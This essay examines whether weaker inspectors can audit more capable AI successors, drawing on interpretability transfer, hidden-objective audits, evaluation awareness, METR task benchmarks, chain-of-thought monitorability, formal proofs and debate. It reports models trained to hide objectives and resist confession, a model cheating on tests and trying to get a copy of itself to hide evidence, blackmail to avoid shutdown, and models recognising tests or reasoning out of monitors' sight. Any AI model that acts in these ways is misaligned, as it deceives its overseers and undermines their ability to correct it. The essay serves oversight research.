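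| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 3 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | about 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that recovery weakens as the gap in size grows. The Llama figures in the table only loosely support this. The carried circuits scored about the same in all three cases, and recovery fell mainly because the direct method worked much better on the 8-billion-parameter model than on the 3-billion one. In the Qwen models, the carried circuits were barely better than chance even when the models were close in size. Carrying a circuit from a larger model to a smaller one was also often easier than the reverse, which is little use to a regulator who starts with the early version.

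These results don't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because a direction describes what a network represents at some point, while a circuit describes which parts of the network produce that representation. Similarly, two accounts departments can report a company's profit on the same form but divide up the work differently. Someone who can read one department's form can read the other's, but can't tell from it who did which sums.

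The studies also built their maps from different amounts of information. Armstrong and colleagues could compare thousands of activations for every prompt, while Shao and colleagues had only one importance score for each part of the network. A more detailed method might transfer circuits between models better. For now, inspectors have good reason to try reusing a tool that detects whether a model represents something, but they should expect to start again to learn how the successor reaches its decisions. That will take a lot of resources, and researchers have mostly traced circuits in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

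### Finding a hidden objective

The researchers in all these experiments knew what they were looking for, but an inspector may suspect a hidden aim without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this situation in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias favoured recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes.

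Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights (its parameters) and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to elicit behavior that would reveal the objective. Their success is therefore better evidence for the value of access to the weights and data than for the value of reading internals.

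*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this experiment, tried to separate the two. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. They used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat each audit 16 times with different tools.

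The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool raised this to 58% without reading the model's internals. This tool used another AI to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. None of the five tools that read or altered activations did as well, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

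The tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, though three other tools did better. In another case, a model was cheating on programming tests. The autoencoder detected features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to use this good clue and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. As the sceptic of inspection tools had objected, somebody still has to work out what the tools' output means.

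The usefulness of the internal tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. All these models had the same 70-billion-parameter base, so a tool could fail on a successor of the same size because its developers had trained it differently.

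Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their audits may be too easy. They implanted each behaviour with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. The results also do not show that access to internals is unnecessary. In another auditing game they cite, teams that could only send prompts could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Reading what a model is ready to say

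A newer tool went back to the model with the chocolate recipes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never express. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes then and later, and average this over 1,000 texts. The average is a table of numbers, J. Apart from a scaling step, the tool calculates

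word scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of activations at some point in the text and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into words. The words with the highest scores are those the model is most disposed to say, on average over many contexts.

In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of an answer, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for. An inspector who didn't would have found them among ordinary words such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and might not have thought them important.

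The researchers also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Someone asked it to write a program that checks credit card numbers, with no test it could cheat on. When the researchers made it begin its answer with "I", the top words included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a comparison model's included "code" and "request". Later safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it. The signal did not appear on questions unrelated to programming, so an inspector who asked only those would have missed it.

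Another experiment showed that these representations affect what a model does. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It refused in all 180 trials, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 trials, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

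The tool can name only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense to people. It also mostly detects concepts the model uses in deliberate reasoning, which is a more serious weakness for inspecting successors. Gurnee and colleagues found that automatic processing largely bypasses these representations, and suggest that a well-practised bad habit might bypass them too. A more capable successor may do automatically what the early version had to reason through. The tool could then detect fewer concepts in the successor, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that the model's aims had improved.

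### Concepts with no human name

All these tests depended on concepts people already have. Someone had to label correct answers or recognise "fraud" as a bad sign. An inspector could not do this if a smarter system planned its actions using concepts people lack.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may already use "xeno-representations", distinctions that a network makes and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. A distinction doesn't qualify just because a language lacks a word for it. Russian, for example, has separate words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference and learn the words.

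Part of the argument is about counting. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all possible descriptions fit in a single numbered list. An idealised network with infinitely many possible states has more properties than any such list could hold, so most of those properties have no description.

Real networks are finite, but there is a similar mismatch. About 2^4,755 different texts of 1,000 characters can be written with 26 letters and a space, while there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting the small black-and-white pictures in Yudkowsky's argument about smiling faces. Almost none of those rules can therefore be described in 1,000 characters. But training does not choose rules at random, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use rules that people cannot understand.

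The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that capable systems will come to represent the world in the same way because they are all learning about the same world. If this is true, and human concepts also reflect how the world is, a smarter system may well use many of our concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić have since found that the evidence looks much weaker once the measures of similarity account for the models' size. Different models still represent the same things as most alike, but the overall structure of their representations matches much less.

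Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that the overall shape of activations matched closely across their 11 models, but that a map fitted on one kind of text usually failed on another.

Even if all models converged on the same internal representations, that would not give people the concepts they lack. All modern engineers agree about how an air conditioner works, but their agreement would not help a thirteenth-century engineer inspect one. Convergence is a good reason to expect a tool that works on one model to work on another, but a weaker reason to expect people to understand what the tool finds.

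People can also learn new concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. The researchers extracted concepts from its network that did not appear in human games, and taught them to four of the world's best players using example positions. All four then improved on positions that used these concepts.

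This shows that people can learn a concept that was previously unknown to them. But the researchers kept only concepts that they could first teach to another AI, and the people they taught were grandmasters. An inspector would also have to examine concepts that are hard to teach. Chess also makes it easy to tell whether a lesson has worked, by checking whether the players find better moves.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could teach people its concepts in conversation, with examples and quizzes. Researchers would test people's understanding by asking them to predict whether a concept applied to new cases, then comparing their answers with the model's. If researchers took the correct answers from the model's activations, they would not have to trust its explanation. A dishonest model could still give a simpler explanation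 that fitted every test case but failed on the cases that mattered.

Inspectors may not always need to understand a concept to use it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can locate an unnamed pattern, record when it is active, and change it to see what happens. If the same pattern had appeared before several acts of sabotage, inspectors could treat its return as a warning without knowing what it meant. But they would first need to have seen the sabotage, and a system that waits to act until it can win would give them no earlier cases.

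## Do behavioural tests and written reasoning stay informative?

Inspectors who cannot read a model's internals well enough have to judge it by what it does and what it writes. Regulators and outside evaluators rely mostly on this evidence, and both kinds worked on simple systems. Whether they keep working depends both on how capable the new model is and on how much it differs from the models the inspectors learned on.

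### Running out of hard tasks

To approve a system because it is too weak to do serious harm, a regulator needs to know an upper limit on its abilities. Testers can find that limit only by giving the system tasks that it fails.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's best-known test, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR times skilled people on most of its hundred-odd software tasks and gives the agent six attempts at each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

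A simple curve of this kind gives the chance of success as

1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ H)

where t is the time a person needs and H is the time horizon. Imagine that the longest tasks in the suite take 16 hours and that there are ten of them. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours should complete about seven, and an agent with a horizon of 80 hours about eight. (These numbers are invented.) One lucky success could therefore double the estimate.

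METR ran into this problem in 2026. People could do most of its original tasks in eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In May METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

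In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

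| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR's usual rule of counting these attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. If METR counts the attempts as successes, it credits the model with work it didn't do, although breaking into the hidden part of a test is also a skill that should worry an inspector. If METR leaves the attempts out, it loses all the data for several long tasks, which it needs most to find the upper limit.

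METR did not consider any of these values robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR, as an outside inspector, had to rely on the developer's own figures and on the assumption that Sol resembled earlier models, an assumption that an inspection of a successor should check.

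AI systems exploited loopholes long before there were chatbots. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour. They illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot that, if rewarded in training for reducing visible clutter, may hide things in the wrong cupboards. They think the newest models' abilities can make such failures worse. A more capable model will find loopholes that its testers missed, so a test that was fair for an early version may not be fair for its successor, even if the tasks are still hard enough.

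Testers can write harder tasks. In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information. The models failed other tasks in the new suite. Some tasks required them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of these useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The old suite's limit therefore came from its particular tasks. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to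 measure.

Harder tests take more time and work. A round of testing on the old suite already took METR at least one to two weeks, because the software often broke and several people had to review suspected cheating. Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate. Timing three people on each of fifty week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. People also have to mark open-ended tasks. In the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could write software tasks hard enough to remain useful through 2026.

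New tasks also change the results for old, unchanged models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. To measure how far a successor has moved beyond the early version, an inspector therefore has to test both on the new suite, which requires having kept a working copy of the early version.

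### Judges that had only seen older models

When every new model gets full marks, testers can still look at how it got them. Two students may both solve an equation, one in three lines and the other in two pages. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate models' abilities this way.

The researchers grouped existing models by the half-year of their release and used one group, whose abilities they knew, to estimate the abilities of the next. They treated a question as too easy if the three best older models all answered it correctly. They gave each estimation method only the newer models' correct answers to these questions, with their reasoning and any use of tools, then checked the estimates against the newer models' results on the harder questions.

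The best method was to have a language model compare two transcripts and judge which one showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for guessing that each new model was as able as the average older one. The improvement was clearest in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, the judge was also more accurate than the guess on all six closed commercial models that the researchers tried, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it did not see their reasoning.

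The judge's error did not measurably increase when a new model was further ahead of the best older one. This supports the view that inspection can survive a growing capability gap, but the newer models were only half a year ahead, and none had a known reason to hide its ability.

The same approach failed badly on maths in early 2025, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers used judges from late 2024, before such models were common. The average squared error was 0.24 on three new models of the older kind but 6.20 on five reasoning models, because the judges underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. On a standard scale of this type, a model that is 2.5 units better than expected will correctly answer about 92% of the questions on which the judge expected it to get half right.

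The evidence mostly supports the view that inspectors can handle a change of degree but not a change of kind, with two reservations. The first reasoning models were also much better at maths, so the size of the improvement may have contributed to the judges' failure to beat the simple guess. The judges also did no better than the simple guess in three other periods in maths or science, including early 2026, when no comparable change took place.

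An inspector in early 2025 could not have detected the error from the scores. The researchers found it only because they had harder questions to check against, and inspectors use this method when they have no harder questions left. But the inspector could have known that the new models worked differently, because their developers advertised it. A regulator could suspend approval of the testing method after any such change, until inspectors had recalibrated it on the new kind of model.

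### Models that recognise the test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves differently as a result, harder tasks and better judges do not help.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of test runs in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. They also found that models misbehaved less when they believed they were being tested than when they believed they were not, so this awareness was affecting the test results.

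Later reports describe similar behaviour. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that models now more commonly tell tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. But how often a model mentions tests depends heavily on the test and the model, so 20.6% is not an estimate for today's models in general.

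A count of how often a model writes that it suspects a test can be too low, because the model may recognise a test without writing so. The count can also exaggerate the problem. A model that suspects a test in 20% of tests and 20% of real tasks cannot tell the two apart, so it would have no safe moment to misbehave. If it suspects a test in 20% of tests but only 1% of an equal number of real tasks, its suspicions are right about 95% of the time. Inspectors need both rates, and they can measure the rate in real tasks only if the developer lets them see how people use the model.

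In the Bayes example, which used invented numbers, the inspector learned almost nothing from a pass once unsafe systems could recognise the test. METR draws a related conclusion about Sol, which cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done. OpenAI also told METR about cases in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was reassured that these faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. But METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because the models may have learned to avoid detection.

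Treating good behaviour as suspicious would be a poor rule for a regulator, since a safer model would also show fewer faults.

METR argues that tests before release cannot distinguish the two cases, and that evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so. Its reassurance about Sol is also limited, because catching a model that hides things clumsily does not show that the same monitoring would catch one that hides them well.

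Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from records of real use, or by watching the model after release. They can also suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their blackmail experiment. But testers would still have to stage any chance for the model to seize power, and a capable model might notice that it was staged.

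### Why models write their reasoning down

A model that recognises a test may write this in its reasoning, which is how researchers arrived at the figures of 2% and 20.6%. Inspectors can therefore use written reasoning to tell when to distrust a behavioural test, but only as long as the model needs to write down the relevant thoughts.

A language model passes its text through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model must write an intermediate result and read it back, much as people use paper for long multiplication, so the text is part of the calculation. On an easy problem, the model can reach its answer first and write a justification afterwards.

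Suppose a problem takes 100 steps in a row (the numbers here are invented). A model that can do 10 steps without writing anything down has to record at least nine intermediate results. One that can do 50 has to record one, and one that can do 100 doesn't have to record any. So a better model can do more reasoning without leaving a record. Models will still need to write out long, complicated plans for some time, but the decision to deceive someone, which an inspector would most like to see, may take only a few steps.

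Developers could also make written reasoning less useful through how they train and design their models. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning in language that people can follow. If training punishes bad thoughts in the text, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. For this reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its chain of thought. A developer could also design a model that passes its intermediate results along as activations, which would leave no text to read.

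The evidence on whether this is already happening is mixed. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that most frontier models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale they studied. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessors. The earlier result held for the models tested, but OpenAI could not have relied on it for Astra. OpenAI did detect the decline, so its method of measuring monitorability was still somewhat informative about the newer model.

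### Whether a monitor can use what it reads

Monitorability can fall without a model becoming less honest. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which people often confuse. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, reading the reasoning and the answer, detects it more accurately than a simple baseline would. A monitor can fail on faithful reasoning because the subject is too hard for it, and can succeed without faithful reasoning if the answer alone reveals the behaviour.

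In their first experiment, an open model with 14 billion parameters looked for security faults in code across 200 tasks. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with identifying a fault, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote was connected to how it reached its verdict.

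A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. It chose the right label 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across this model and two larger ones, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

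In one case, the model generated a false explanation of how a program would write past the end of its allotted memory. The supposed cause was that one function would measure a piece of text as shorter than the functions copying it would. All the functions stop at the same end marker, so the fault did not exist. The jury accepted the explanation, but two people reviewing it separately did not. When Li and colleagues gave the jury stricter instructions, it accepted almost nothing.

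In the second experiment, the model answered factual questions after reading a hint that an expert favoured a wrong answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into those where the hint had changed the answer and those where it had not. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning added nothing. The model mentioned the expert in 73% of the selected cases, but the researchers failed in seven attempts to find a compact part of the network responsible for the effect, so they could not confirm that the reasoning described what had happened inside the model.

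These are small experiments on open models well behind the frontier, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. But they point out that once a monitor might be better than people, its agreement with human judges no longer shows that it is right. Someone would have to check it another way, for example by running the program to see whether the reported fault is real.

They propose that anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning should list each link the claim depends on: from the model's computation to the text, from the text to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. For each link, the researchers would report whether tests had supported it, tests had failed to support it, or they had only assumed it. This would help regulators interpret a result like Astra's, because a better monitor might be enough if the model's reasoning had only become harder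 to follow, but might not help if it had become less faithful.

Even a good monitor is not a complete safeguard, because models have sometimes managed to get past monitors in experiments.

### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Testers can write harder tasks, and developers can preserve readable reasoning by not training against the chain of thought and by avoiding designs that reason without writing out the steps. Developers can also use a smaller model that reasons at greater length, which Guan and colleagues found can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to do the same work.

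For a company with millions of users, that adds to the cost of every answer. A rival without this expense can offer a faster or cheaper product. The cost might still be acceptable for the few uses where a hidden plan would do the most damage, such as research on the company's own next model.

Inspectors also need to see a model's original written reasoning. A company may show outsiders only a summary, and Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove doubts and changes of mind, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so access to the original is possible, and regulators could require it for every model that reasons in text. If a developer's next model reasoned without writing text and performed better as a result, regulators would have to decide whether to forbid it.

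## Can a weaker inspector check a stronger system?

An inspector who cannot follow how a model reached its answer may still be able to check the answer. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand is slow, because someone who tries dividing it by each prime number in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Anyone told that the factors are 83 and 97 can check this in a minute by multiplying them. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a phone can still do the multiplication instantly, but nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time on today's computers. A weak inspector can therefore catch every wrong answer to a factoring problem, however clever or dishonest the system that gave it.

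A ten-year plan for a country's economy has no such check. Officials could confirm that the budget adds up, but whether the plan works depends on how millions of people respond to it. Even after ten years, they would know only how the economy had done under this plan, not how it would have done under another. If a much smarter system had written the plan, they would have to trust the plan or ignore it.

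### Proofs too long to read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems in the process. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

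*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel could not have discovered any of these proofs, but if it accepts one, the theorem is true unless the kernel has a bug. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages so that each can check the others.

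The rest need human readers. One expert spending a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need almost 14 years, so checking this model's work without a machine can take longer than producing it. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, of which Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he says he worries about the majority without a Lean proof, because some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

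Asking another AI to assess a proof does not replace checking it with the kernel. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) gave one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which dismissed it as "a serious hallucination". A reader cannot tell from this response whether the proof was wrong or Sol had failed to follow it.

People still have to confirm that the theorem Lean checked is the one they care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statement is usually much easier than reading the proof. One manuscript proves a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out, in 199 pages. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition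 of the function, so a specialist can check those nine lines and leave the 199 pages to Lean.

The method still worked on a far longer proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the same function, with Claude's help. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

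A verified proof does not guarantee that the explanation published with it is correct. OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Inspectors who relied on the paper would have studied an argument that Lean had never checked.

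A correct proof also doesn't show its author's aims. A model that planned to betray its developers could write the same valid proof as one that did not. Proofs are useful because people can safely believe a theorem from a system they distrust. But even if Lean had verified all 722 manuscripts, a regulator would still not know how the model would behave with access to a bank's computers. To approve the model itself in this way, the regulator would need a proof about its behaviour.

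### What no checker can do

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. This applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. Properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 100 lines, are easy to check, but safety depends on what a program does.

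The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose someone had written a perfect safety checker. A program that runs forever and outputs nothing presumably counts as safe. (If it counts as unsafe, the same argument works with the labels swapped.) Let H be some program that is unsafe. To find out whether any program P ever finishes, write a new program that does two things:

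1. Run P and ignore its result.
2. Run H.

If P finishes, the new program then does what H does, so it is unsafe. If P never finishes, the new program never reaches the second step, so it is safe. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Turing showed that no program can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues apply almost the same construction to AI. They imagine a containment program that determines whether a superintelligence's actions would harm people and stops it if they would. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so the containment program would have to judge every program correctly, which is impossible.

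In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that a checker could in principle verify one fixed, finite system, although this might take impossibly long. But he proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped developing can remain certified as safe. He argues that appointing a second AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need auditing itself.

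The usual reply is that these theorems are about checkers that must give the right answer for every possible program. They don't rule out proving that one particular program is safe, and its designers can write it so that the proof is manageable. In 2009 researchers did this for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, proving that it meets its specification.

A checker may also return "not proven". If regulators refused every program with that result, they would reject some safe programs but never approve an unsafe one. Lean similarly checks whether a supplied proof is valid, not whether the theorem is true. Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification rules out a general procedure for carrying an old result over to a new version. Under this approach, developers would have to supply a new proof for each version, so regulators should inspect again after every change.

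It is less clear how much this helps with today's AI. A trained network does a fixed amount of calculation for each word and can read only a limited length of text, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and someone could in principle test them all. Undecidability is therefore not the main obstacle. But a network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long, and a proof has to cover all of them without trying each one. For ordinary software, a proof can do this by following the structure that the programmers chose, but nobody chose the structure inside a trained network. Researchers have proved limited facts about small networks, such as that tiny changes to certain images never alter the label, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network.

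The seL4 researchers also had a specification to prove, whereas nobody has an exact one for a harmless AI. For now, formal proof is more useful for the software around a model, such as its sandbox or the program that controls its access to files. A powerful AI could help write that software and its proofs, even if nobody trusted it, because a weak checker could verify the result.

### Two debaters and a weak judge

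A checker can sometimes establish facts he cannot see for himself by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

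Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power, tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks random questions, so a prover who lies risks being caught. Such proofs can establish far more than the colours of two balls, but someone first has to state the claim in exact mathematical terms.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to try to get similar power for ordinary questions. Two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. The idea is that a judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument may recognise it once the opponent points it out.

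*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first defends the calculation step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

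Irving, Christiano and Amodei worked out how much debate could achieve in theory. They assumed a judge who can do only quick calculations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge who reads a single AI's argument can settle the problems in a class called NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Factoring problems belong to this class. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

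Two competing AIs can let a judge check a claim that is too large to check directly. Suppose one AI claims that White can force a win in a board game within 40 moves, with 30 legal choices at each move. There are about 10^59 possible games, so nobody could check them all, and there may be no short proof that the claim is true. But the judge can tell the two AIs to play, with the first as White. If both play perfectly, White will win within 40 moves exactly when the claim is true, so the judge has to understand only the final position of that one game.

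The result depends on perfect play. An AI that correctly believes White can win but cannot find the winning moves will lose the game and mislead the judge. Real debaters will often be in this position, because the questions people need help with are hard.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by turning an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and makes the steps so difficult that neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so it knows there is a mistake. But the rules require it to name the wrong step, and a random guess will be right 1% of the time. The judge cannot reject every argument in which nobody can find a mistake, because that would mean rejecting correct arguments too. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it had arisen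 unplanned in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the mistake. One AI, Alice, divides her argument into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a claim and argue that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example with 100 steps, Bob can give each step a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know which step is wrong either, so she cannot reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong, and she loses.

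They prove that, in this protocol, an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, but only if she can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the probabilities.

An argument in which all 100 steps must be true is not stable. Suppose every step is certain, but Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If he treats the steps as independent, he will give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100). An argument based on many separate tests, most of them sufficient on their own, is much less sensitive to small errors like his. The protocol rejects a true conclusion when Alice has only unstable arguments for it. This is safer for an inspector than accepting a false conclusion, but it would be a serious drawback if many important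 truths have no stable argument.

The guarantee also has limits. It assumes that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies and that human judgement of the smallest claims is correct. It holds only on average over many questions, so a debater could deceive the judge on one question in 10,000 with little effect on the average, and an AI might choose the question that mattered most. Three of the paper's six authors later found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. A regulator would be wise to ask for a machine-checked proof before relying on the theorem.

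Still, debate could in principle work for questions that Lean cannot check. If the debaters can divide "would this plan put people in danger?" into claims that a person can judge, nobody has to state the question as a theorem.

### What the checker's own mistakes cost

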